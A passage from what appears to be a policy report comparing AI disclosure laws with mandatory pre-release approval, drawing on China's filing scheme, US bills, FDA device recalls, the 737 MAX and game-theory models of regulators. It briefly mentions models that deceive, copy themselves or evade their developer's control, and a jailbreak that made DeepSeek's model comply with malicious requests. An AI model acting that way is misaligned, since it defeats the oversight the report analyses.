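Supporters reply that even a modest promise is worth more when the state can enforce it. A company that quietly dropped a voluntary pledge risked only criticism. Under SB 53, it must follow its framework, and if it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and explain why. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate risks if no outsider can check, but argues that a written record lets regulators hold the developer to account later. Publicity may also push companies to promise more.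 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

This reply is convincing for specific promises and much less so for vague ones. The attorney general can prove that a risk tier is missing, but it is much harder to prove that a company failed to take "appropriate" precautions if the company also decides what is appropriate. A developer can also abandon an expensive promise just before it applies, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

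A second defence is that lawmakers can learn from disclosures what to require next. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly presents disclosure as a source of information for later policy. The past year gives this argument some support, because the Hugging Face hack exposed a gap that lawmakers can now close. But they learned about the gap from OpenAI's voluntary statement, not from the reporting system they had created. If a disclosure law is meant to gather evidence for later rules, it should at least require developers to report the events that would change lawmakers' minds.

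California could fix much of this without requiring approval before release. It could make developers report any unauthorised access to an outside system, even if no one was hurt. It could also set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework, such as tests for named risks and at least one outside evaluation, as the European code already does for most new models. Lawmakers would have to make these changes, because the Department of Technology's annual review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not how it defines an incident.

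## Mandatory approval before release

Under a disclosure law, a developer can release a model as soon as it has published the required documents. If approval is required, a developer that skips review cannot legally sell the model, and one that fails review must fix the problem or cancel the launch. In the formula above, approval therefore raises both the chance that a developer submits its model (*s*) and the chance that a finding changes the release (*a*).

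OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, according to CSIS. Federal politicians then turned against regulation, and lawmakers elsewhere settled on published safety frameworks. By December 2026, there were three bills in Congress that would let the government block a dangerous model.

### How an application would proceed

The developer submits an application describing the model, its users and its safeguards, and would normally hand over a working copy of the model with the safeguards removed. The authority then checks that the application is complete. In many approval systems, the deadline for a decision starts to run only once the authority has confirmed this, so an authority that is behind schedule can gain time by asking for another document.

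The law must specify whether the developer, an outside evaluator or the authority's own staff will run the tests used as evidence. It must also set a standard of proof, which is where approval differs most from a power to block. Suppose the tests leave a 10% chance that a model would give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. On the same evidence, the authority refuses the model if the developer must show that the chance is below 5%, but the model is released if the government must show that it is above 50%.

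A strict standard also requires more testing. By the earlier calculation, if 1,000 attacks on a safeguard all fail, testers can rule out only success rates above about 3 in 1,000. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 failures in a row.

The law must specify what happens when the authority misses its deadline. Suppose 30 models arrive each year and the authority can review 20. If silence counts as refusal, the queue grows by 10 models a year, and after two years a new applicant waits about 12 months. Counting silence as approval prevents waits past the deadline, but a third of the models are released without review.

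An authority can also approve a model with conditions. It might limit the first release to hospitals and utilities, require a particular filter, or demand a report on every serious jailbreak. Conditions are useful when the evidence is mixed, because the authority can allow the uses it understands and learn from them before it allows the rest.

A developer that disagrees with the decision needs somewhere to appeal. An ordinary court may take a year, and by then the model has lost most of its value. The judge may also know little about the tests. A panel of technical experts that decides within weeks would be more useful, provided the developer can see enough of the evidence to respond to it.

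Changes after release are harder to regulate than in most industries because developers constantly adjust their models and filters. If every change needed a new approval, a developer that discovered a flaw in a safeguard would have to wait for approval before fixing it. American law partly solves this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting a manufacturer ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. An AI law could similarly let developers strengthen safeguards under an approved plan, and require a new review only for a large gain in capability.

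### China's security assessment and filing

China has the main working example of mandatory approval. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people, which covers most chatbots. In practice the filing works as an approval, because a company waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, to accept it before opening the service to everyone. The measures exempt models that a company uses only for research or among its own staff.

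The company first tests its own service. It then submits the results, along with details of its training data and filters, to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there test the model with their own questions, and then the national office makes the final decision.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document with unusually precise pass marks. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks and requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

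Most of the scheme concerns content. Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the government, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights, and reliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The document's introductory text tells companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no tests for these abilities.

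The pass marks suit that purpose. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That limit may be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be far too lenient for instructions on spreading a disease.

Companies have found the process slow and sometimes unclear. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that an AI company in Hangzhou wasn't told clearly why it failed its first attempt, asked other companies what to change, and passed after several months. Approvals have nevertheless grown quickly. The CAC counted 302 services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025, an increase of about 31 a month. Another 306 products had gone through a simpler local registration because they used a model that had already passed. The regulator lists only the services that passed, so outsiders can't calculate how many failed.

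That pace depends on a fairly light test. If a thorough examination for catastrophic risk takes ten people three months, as in the earlier example, completing 31 a month would take about 930 people working full-time.

Passing is also weak evidence that a model resists misuse. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI ran the downloadable weights without the filters DeepSeek adds to its own service, and a US agency is not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor. Still, DeepSeek's chatbot has to meet the scheme's requirements because it is open to the Chinese public, and anyone can download the weights behind it.

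### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the frontier oversight part of a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says this version allowed the government to suspend a model's development or deployment, but overrode new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure.

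In September, Senate negotiators were working on a similar exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged senators in a letter not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They also asked that the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards.

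The three bills under consideration all leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues call the act the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. Private verification organisations would evaluate the models, and the government could block a dangerous one.

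Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, also relies on private verifiers. It is the only one of the three that amounts to full licensing, because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three, mainly because CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require meaningful human oversight of their development. They think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

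The sponsors describe the power to halt a model more narrowly. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls it "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill would not apply for 18 months. At the rate Roodman and Bye measured, the price of a given capability falls about 47-fold in that time. The emergency power would have to cover those 18 months, before the evaluators who could best justify its use were in place.

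Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Registered evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk.

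Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The word "imminent" supports that reading, because a reviewer may be able to show that a model would help build a weapon but not that anyone is about to build one. Officials did not have to meet such a threshold when they forced Fable 5 offline in June, though a published threshold would have given Anthropic something definite to contest.

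### The Amodei and Hassabis plans

Amodei's public position goes further than his company's draft. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked that the government be able to block or deter the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, while warning against heavy-handed power. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added a power to block risky training. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) sorts the proposals under five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, employee-like access for evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

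Under the speed limit, a developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Unlike a review tied to the public launch, the wait would begin when internal use does, and its fixed length wouldn't depend on an agency finishing its work. But it would only delay the danger unless evaluators used the time to test the model.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would begin as a voluntary scheme and later become mandatory. During the voluntary stage, its staff could learn how to test models and developers could challenge bad tests before the body had the power to block a release. The weak point is the change to mandatory rules, because if it needs a new decision by politicians, developers can join the voluntary scheme to postpone the law, as in Glachant's model of agreements that companies expect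 to outlast. Writing a date or capability level for the change into the original law would make that harder.

The table compares the plans. Its last column follows from each plan's basic design, but a final text could add a different rule for missed deadlines.

| Proposal | Who reviews | Who can block | If the review runs late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | The federal regulator, by withholding approval | The model waits |
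| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary | The model waits if testing must finish first; otherwise the secretary has to act |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verification organisations | The federal government | Release goes ahead unless the government blocks it |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | The government, including during training | The fixed wait ends, and work resumes unless the government blocks it |
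| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself | Nobody while the scheme is voluntary | No legal effect while the scheme is voluntary |

Government reviewers could be faster and more independent than private verifiers, since there are only about five frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a private industry of assessors would have to start from scratch.

### Delay and deadlines

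The most obvious drawback of approval is delay. If every release waits three months for a decision, new models arrive as often as before, but three months later. Because prices fall so quickly, users would at any moment be paying nearly twice as much for a given capability as they would without the wait. They would also wait three months longer for any medical or scientific help the newest models can give.

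A delay that applies to everyone harms competition less than a voluntary one, because no developer loses its place by complying. Early access for trusted partners, as in the executive order, also recovers some of the benefit lost to the delay. Neither point helps if a backlog at the agency extends the wait from three months to twelve.

Deadlines prevent that, but they can lead to hasty decisions. Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and agreed in return to decide on most applications by a set date. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before the deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and withdrawals are rare enough that a few cases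 can change the estimate. The pattern is still a reason to let reviewers extend a deadline once, with a written explanation.

### What medical devices show about evidence

Supporters of approval expect a demanding review to keep more bad products off the market than a light one. American medical devices offer a test because they reach patients by two main routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence from the manufacturer. Most others need only clearance, which requires showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

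In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA placed in its most serious class, for defects that could cause serious injury or death. Cleared devices accounted for 80 of the recalls (71%) and approved devices for 21 (19%). The rest mostly involved devices exempt from both routes. The researchers concluded that the FDA should review more high-risk devices through the stricter approval route.

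These shares can't be compared directly, because far more devices take the easier route. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA cleared about 12,160 devices from 2003 to 2007. Over the same period, the FDA approved about 170 new devices and about 670 changes to devices it had already approved.

| Route | Serious recalls, 2005–2009 | Devices passed, 2003–2007 | Recalls per 1,000 |
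|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 80 | about 12,160 | 6.6 |
| Approval, new devices only | 21 | about 170 | 124 |
| Approval, including changes | 21 | about 840 | 25 |

The correction reverses the result. Approved devices had four to nineteen times as many serious recalls per device that passed as cleared ones did. These rates are rough because the periods don't match exactly and some of the recalled devices were older. But Dubin and colleagues (2021) followed individual devices from 2008 to 2017 and also found that approved devices were about 2.7 times as likely as cleared ones to have any recall, and about seven times as likely to have one of the most serious kind.

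The stricter route takes heart valves and implanted defibrillators, whose faults can kill, while the easier one takes many products whose faults seldom do. The recall figures mostly reflect this difference, so they don't show that clinical evidence makes devices more dangerous, and neither side can use them alone to settle whether approval works.

Two related metal hip implants sold by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, give a closer comparison. American rules required clinical evidence for one, and the FDA rejected it in 2009 because the company's data were inadequate, Barry Meier reported in the *New York Times* in 2012. The other used much the same metal cup, but the FDA had cleared it in 2005 as similar to older hips, and American surgeons went on implanting it. DePuy recalled both in August 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation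 within five years. About 93,000 people worldwide had received one. The requirement for clinical evidence kept a bad design off the American market, but nearly the same design was allowed in because it resembled older products. One case can't show how often that happens.

The case is relevant to AI because a new model often resembles its predecessor, and the European code of practice already makes an exception for similar models. Suppose a model counts as similar if it is at most 5% worse than the last one on some measure of risk. After ten such steps, the newest model could be 63% worse than the first, even though each model passed its comparison. Reviewers could prevent this by comparing each model with a fixed limit, or with the last model they fully examined.

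A fixed limit requires a pass mark, and there is no agreed one for catastrophic risk. Medical device law uses a loose standard, "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", which the FDA makes more definite through guidance for particular kinds of device. Stern (2017), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spent 34% longer in approval than the next one, a difference of about 7.2 months. The novelty of the technology explained little of this difference, and approval times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines. An AI authority could similarly begin with a broad legal standard and publish detailed criteria for hacking or biology as it learns. In the first year or two, though, developers would have to guess, much as the company in Hangzhou did.

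### The Boeing 737 MAX and the shortage of experts

Approval can also fail when the law is strict and the authority has every power it needs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had first designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time during rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

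Part of the reason is that the FAA had given much of the work back to Boeing. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. According to the inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX, or 87%, by November 2016. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that acted for the agency. A congressional investigation later cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure.

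The FAA also reacted slowly once it had evidence of danger. After the first crash, it ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to a failure. In December 2018, it estimated in an internal analysis that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless the software was fixed. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the fix. China grounded it the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later.

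Defenders of delegation reply that the FAA can't do everything itself. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation also isn't always dangerous, since aviation became very safe during decades in which the FAA delegated much of its work. The FAA's mistake with the MAX was delegating review of a new and critical function without knowing enough about it to judge whether it should.

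An AI regulator would have an even greater shortage of experts, because the developers employ most of the people who understand the newest models and can pay them more. The SAFE AI Act would do nearly the opposite of what the FAA does, by putting government employees inside the company instead of giving company employees the government's job. The private verifiers in the other two bills fall between these two arrangements, because they would not be the developer's employees but might depend on its fees. The Gujarat study shows how badly that dependence can distort a report.

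With only a handful of developers to review, the government could examine the most dangerous functions itself and delegate only routine checks. It would also need to require developers that change something reviewers have already examined to send them the new assessment, not just a description of the change. The MAX's certification lacked this requirement in practice.

### Large companies, foreign rivals and political control

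An approval requirement can protect the companies that already dominate an industry. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its position. David Sacks made a similar charge about the November plan, calling it "regulatory capture". CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI also supports mandatory outside reviews, which could reflect a wish to protect its position or a sincere concern about safety.

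Evidence from medical devices gives the charge some support. In an industry-funded survey by Makower and colleagues (2010), companies estimated that bringing a device to market cost an average of about $31 million through clearance and $94 million through approval, and attributed most of each amount to dealing with the FDA. Respondents had a reason to exaggerate, and the approved devices were also more complicated. Stern's evidence, which is less open to that criticism, shows that small companies were less likely than large ones to introduce the first device of a new kind. This is consistent with small companies finding the long, uncertain wait harder to finance.

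Coverage thresholds and subsidised tests would spare most small AI developers that expense, but they would not help a new company that wants to compete at the frontier. Clear criteria may help such a company more than money would, because it could then predict what its first application needs.

Critics also fear that requiring approval would let foreign developers take the lead. That risk depends on whether the law delays only public release or also limits internal use. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and has to wait three months to release a model publicly. Its lead in released products would shrink to three months, but it could still use the model internally and would be no slower in building the next one. Limits on internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan, would also reduce its lead in development. That is a much greater loss, and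 it is easier to justify if other countries accept similar limits.

China's experience weakens the simplest version of this fear. Since 2023, Chinese companies have needed the regulator's approval to release a chatbot to the public, and they have stayed close enough to the frontier to worry American officials. But most of the Chinese review concerns speech, so it doesn't show how a demanding test for weapons or loss of control would affect their progress. A US federal law would also have the same trouble as the state laws in dealing with foreign developers that post their weights online.

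The Chinese scheme is a stronger warning about political misuse. A government that can withhold approval because of dangerous capabilities can also withhold it to suppress unwelcome opinions or to punish a company that has offended it. American courts would restrain the suppression of opinions more than Chinese courts do. Punishment of a company would be harder to prevent under the SAFE AI Act, because the commerce secretary, a political appointee, would decide whether to block a release, and some of the evidence would be secret.

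The bill's sponsors promise due process, and several ordinary rules would help secure it. The law could limit the grounds for refusal to listed dangers, prohibit refusals based on the content of a model's political answers, and require written reasons that an independent panel can read in full. The suspension of Fable 5 suggests that such rules matter even without an approval requirement.

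## What makes the public trust a review

How much people trust a review scheme may not match how much safer it makes models. Anyone who believed Gujarat's old audits, for example, would have thought the factories far cleaner than they were. Trust is justified if the scheme stops most dangerous models, which depends on the four steps in the formula above.

Voluntary seals can mislead people too. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) found that sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without its seal. Certifiers did little checking, and dubious sites had much to gain from looking respectable. Brundage and colleagues cite research from several industries showing that audits make a company's claims more credible than self-reporting does. A lax audit could also make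 those claims more credible if readers mistook it for a strict one.

Too little trust also does harm, because people who don't know that a review has made a model safer may avoid using it when it would help them. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults, found that trust in AI was low and largely unchanged over the past year, although government testing had expanded. The survey measured trust in the technology, so it can't show whether people had heard of the tests.

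### Who the public wants to do the testing

AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June, has the clearest question about whether review should be legally required. Respondents chose between letting companies decide whether the federal government tests their most advanced models before release and requiring companies to submit those models for testing. They preferred the requirement by 65% to 22%, and 14% weren't sure. The government does the testing in both options, so the answers mainly show whether respondents think developers should be free to refuse.

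In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a May survey of 750 Republican voters, 71% wanted the law to require independent testing, 17% preferred companies to test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards. The first two options differed in who does the testing as well as in whether the law requires it, so some of the 71% may have cared more about independence than compulsion.

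When polls ask only about the tester, respondents favour independent experts over government and companies. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a nationally representative 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% said independent experts should test AI before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. Respondents could evidently choose more than one. Fathom's *AI Governance* also found more trust in independent experts and nonprofits than in federal agencies or technology companies. Fathom has an interest in that result, since its *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* promotes voluntary checks by independent bodies that the government authorises.

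People who want oversight don't necessarily trust anyone to provide it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, and 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable systems at six or higher on a ten-point scale. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". That question was about running systems rather than testing them, but CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found similar doubts about government policy. In Britain, Ada Lovelace Institute polling found 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound. It also found that 84% feared the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public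 interest. UK AISI is open to the same suspicion because it has agreements with those companies.

Some of this support depends on how the question is worded. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) polled 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June and found 89% support for independent review before release, 89% for publishing safety-test results and 80% for letting the government block a risky system. None of these proposals was presented with a drawback. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) puts support for oversight at between 59% and 78%, depending on the question. The lowest figure came from a question about government testing that included a warning that it might slow American AI development. Respondents to the Fathom survey, who numbered 2,036 according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, were split over whether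 companies should prove a product safe for children before launch or launch faster with continued monitoring.

The reviewer's political connections may matter too. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, based on a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in May, found that 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported White House vetting. The two groups supported safety tests equally when the question didn't mention the White House. The questions also differed in other ways, so the comparison only hints that political connections affect trust.

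Several of these sponsors campaign for AI rules, and AIPI used opt-in panels. Even so, question wording alone doesn't easily explain such large majorities for required review. People seem to want a law that requires developers to submit their models for testing by independent experts, which is closer to the Illinois audit law than to CAISI's agreements.

### Labels and published grades

These polls record preferences. To measure trust, researchers would have to describe the same model to several groups, tell each group that a different reviewer had passed it, and compare how willing people were to use it. They could also vary whether the review was voluntary or mandatory.

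Research on certification labels offers fairly close evidence on public trust in reviews. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, includes a 2023 Swiss study by Scharowski and colleagues, who interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. Labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels did more to ease worries about privacy than worries about how well the system worked. The study does not show that people would notice if the audit behind a label were poor.

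Research on restaurant hygiene grades shows how hard it is to tell whether publishing inspection results improves safety. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their grades. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that customers responded to the grades, inspection scores rose, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the health result with better data and found that it did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades appeared, and admissions also fell in nearby counties that had not introduced grades. Customers may well have used the grades, but the evidence that the grades reduced food poisoning is weak.

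### A game between users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models how trust might depend on the regulator's incentives. A user chooses whether to use an AI product, a developer chooses whether to make it safe, and a regulator chooses whether to enforce the rules or cut corners. As in Han and colleagues' race model, players tend to copy whoever in their own group earns more.

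In the paper's main example, a safe product is worth 4 to the user, a sale is worth 4 to the developer, and each use brings the regulator 4 in funding. Safety costs the developer 0.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it punishes the developer, and the punishment costs the developer 1.5. Suppose also that an unsafe product does the user harm worth 4. The table shows what each player earns when the user uses the product.

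| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Cuts corners | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Cuts corners | −4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, nobody earns anything, and a safe developer or an enforcing regulator still loses the 0.5 it has spent.

The regulator earns more by cutting corners, whatever the others do. A harsher penalty for developers wouldn't change that, because the penalty doesn't affect the regulator's earnings. Once the regulator stops enforcing, a developer saves 0.5 by making its product unsafe. Users then stay away, and all three earn nothing instead of 4, 3.5 and 3.5. If an unsafe product were still slightly useful, people would use it anyway, and it would stay unsafe.

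Alalawi and colleagues first try to solve this by having the government reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. With a reward of 2, a regulator facing an unsafe developer earns 5 by enforcing and 4 by cutting corners. A regulator facing a safe developer has nobody to catch, so it still earns more by cutting corners. If everyone uses AI, enforcing is the better choice only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Below that share, regulators cut corners, developers cut safety again, and the cycle restarts. They find such cycles when unsafe products still have some value to users. When unsafe products did net harm, no lasting trust emerged in their simulations with a limited number of players, even with the reward.

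The paper's list of stable states also includes one in which users trust, developers act safely and regulators cut corners. This appears to be an algebra mistake, because a developer facing a lax regulator would earn 4 by dropping its precautions and 3.5 by keeping them.

A better system would also reward regulators for good work when they find nothing wrong. The Gujarat reform paid auditors for accuracy, so they could earn the money as easily at a clean factory as at a dirty one.

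### Why users must recognise a good regulator

The second solution in the paper is for users to trust a product only if its regulator has a good reputation. If all users do this, a regulator that cuts corners loses its users and funding and earns nothing, while one that enforces the rules earns 3.5 when developers are safe. Under enforcement, developers earn 3.5 if they are safe and 2.5 if they are not, so safety, enforcement and trust can support one another.

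Not everyone has to pay attention. Suppose a share *k* of users would leave a lax regulator's market if they recognised it, and they recognise it with probability *d*. The rest trust any regulator. When developers are safe, cutting corners saves the regulator 0.5 per user and costs it 4 × *k* × *d* on average. Enforcement therefore pays if

*k* × *d* > 0.5/4,

or 12.5%. If half of users would leave but only one in five of those could recognise a lax regulator, the product is 10%, which is too low. Doubling their chance of recognising one would be enough. An impressive-looking seal from a careless reviewer works in the opposite direction by reducing *d*.

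Discerning users aren't enough if enforcement costs too much. Alalawi and colleagues also try a cost of 5, more than the regulator's funding of 4, and find that conditional trust no longer makes AI both safe and widely used. They recommend building up government testing capacity and subsidising organisations that make regulation more effective.

The model matches real reviewers least well on funding. CAISI doesn't lose money when people stop using a chatbot, and its reputation would affect its budget only if Congress noticed and cared. Private auditors fit the model better, since a developer has reason to hire a strict auditor if customers value that auditor's approval. But if customers can't tell strict auditors from lenient ones, a developer has more reason to hire a lenient one.

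### Trust as checking less often

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as a user's decision to check a developer less often. Users in the study deal with the same developer over ten rounds. A user can always use the product, never use it, or check every round and stop after finding it unsafe. Two other strategies depend on experience. In one, the user checks until the developer has been safe for three rounds in a row, then checks about a quarter of the time. In the other, the user gives up after three unsafe rounds but checks again occasionally.

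When the developer is safe, the user who learns to trust makes fewer than five checks on average instead of ten. This saves money, and a developer that acts unsafely still risks being caught.

In the paper's example, a developer earns 3.5 a round from a safe product and 4 minus a penalty from an unsafe one. If the penalty is 0.1, the unsafe product earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks. A user who always checks leaves after one round, so the developer averages 0.39 a round over ten rounds. At this penalty, in a market with only these two kinds of user, the safe product earns more once about 11% of users check. If the penalty is above 0.5, the extra cost of safety, the safe product earns more even when nobody checks.

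Users check only if checking reduces their total loss. A user loses 0.8 a round from an unsafe product, so someone who never checks loses 8 over ten rounds. Someone who always checks loses 0.8 in the first round plus some amount for each of the ten checks, and comes out ahead only if that amount is less than 0.72. Even then, every user would rather leave the checking to others once most developers are safe.

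Bashir and colleagues simulated this market with the weak penalty of 0.1. When the cost of checking was low, developers quickly became safe and stayed safe. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users at first trusted developers without checking, then developers exploited them, and use of the product collapsed. In a separate simulation where players learned by trial and error, safety persisted at higher costs. When those players experimented more often, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2, because some users kept checking.

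In the model, the penalty always applies when someone uses an unsafe product. If an authority catches only half of the cases, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect. Easy checking is therefore more valuable when enforcement is unreliable.

Most people can't test a frontier model themselves, but they can share the cost of paying someone who can. If an expert group spends $100,000 examining a published test report and a million customers rely on its conclusions, the check costs 10 cents per customer. If the report is secret, nobody outside the review can examine it.

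### Language models as stand-ins for people

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play user, developer and regulator in Alalawi and colleagues' game. In a single round, making trust conditional on the regulator's reputation had opposite effects on the two models tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o became more trusting as a user and more compliant as a developer and regulator. Mistral Large moved towards refusing to use AI in the user role and breaking the rules in the other two.

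Over ten rounds without that condition, GPT-4o's developers and regulators began cooperatively and became less so, while Mistral's cooperated less at first and then recovered. Giving the players personalities, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, made the two models' results more similar, with both mostly reaching distrust and unsafe products.

These results are weak evidence about people. The two commercial language models gave opposite answers, which is reason to doubt at least one of them, and the study had no human players for comparison. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that training data, or small changes in the payoffs, may have driven some of the choices. The simulations are mainly a reason not to rely on one language model to predict public reactions or design regulation.

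### Secret results, published results and visible refusals

Publishing results matters most when the reviewer has no power to punish. Under a voluntary scheme without penalties, the developer in Alalawi and colleagues' game would save 0.5 by being unsafe, even if every user knew that the reviewer was strict. Customers can change that incentive only if they see how a particular developer's model performed and switch to another developer when it does badly.

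A developer in a voluntary scheme can respond to a bad report by leaving. A reviewer could reduce that risk by giving the developer a fixed period to repair any flaw before publishing the report. It could also list the developers taking part, so that customers can see who has declined. If four of the five leading companies submit their models, customers can reasonably be suspicious of the fifth. Under the unpublished US framework, outsiders can't easily tell whether an absent developer refused or was never eligible.

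A disclosure law gives customers more information, but the developer usually writes it. Checking that information takes less work if all developers report the same tests in the same format. A company that publishes nothing has plainly broken the law, but one that publishes a flattering account is harder to catch unless someone outside the company can verify the results.

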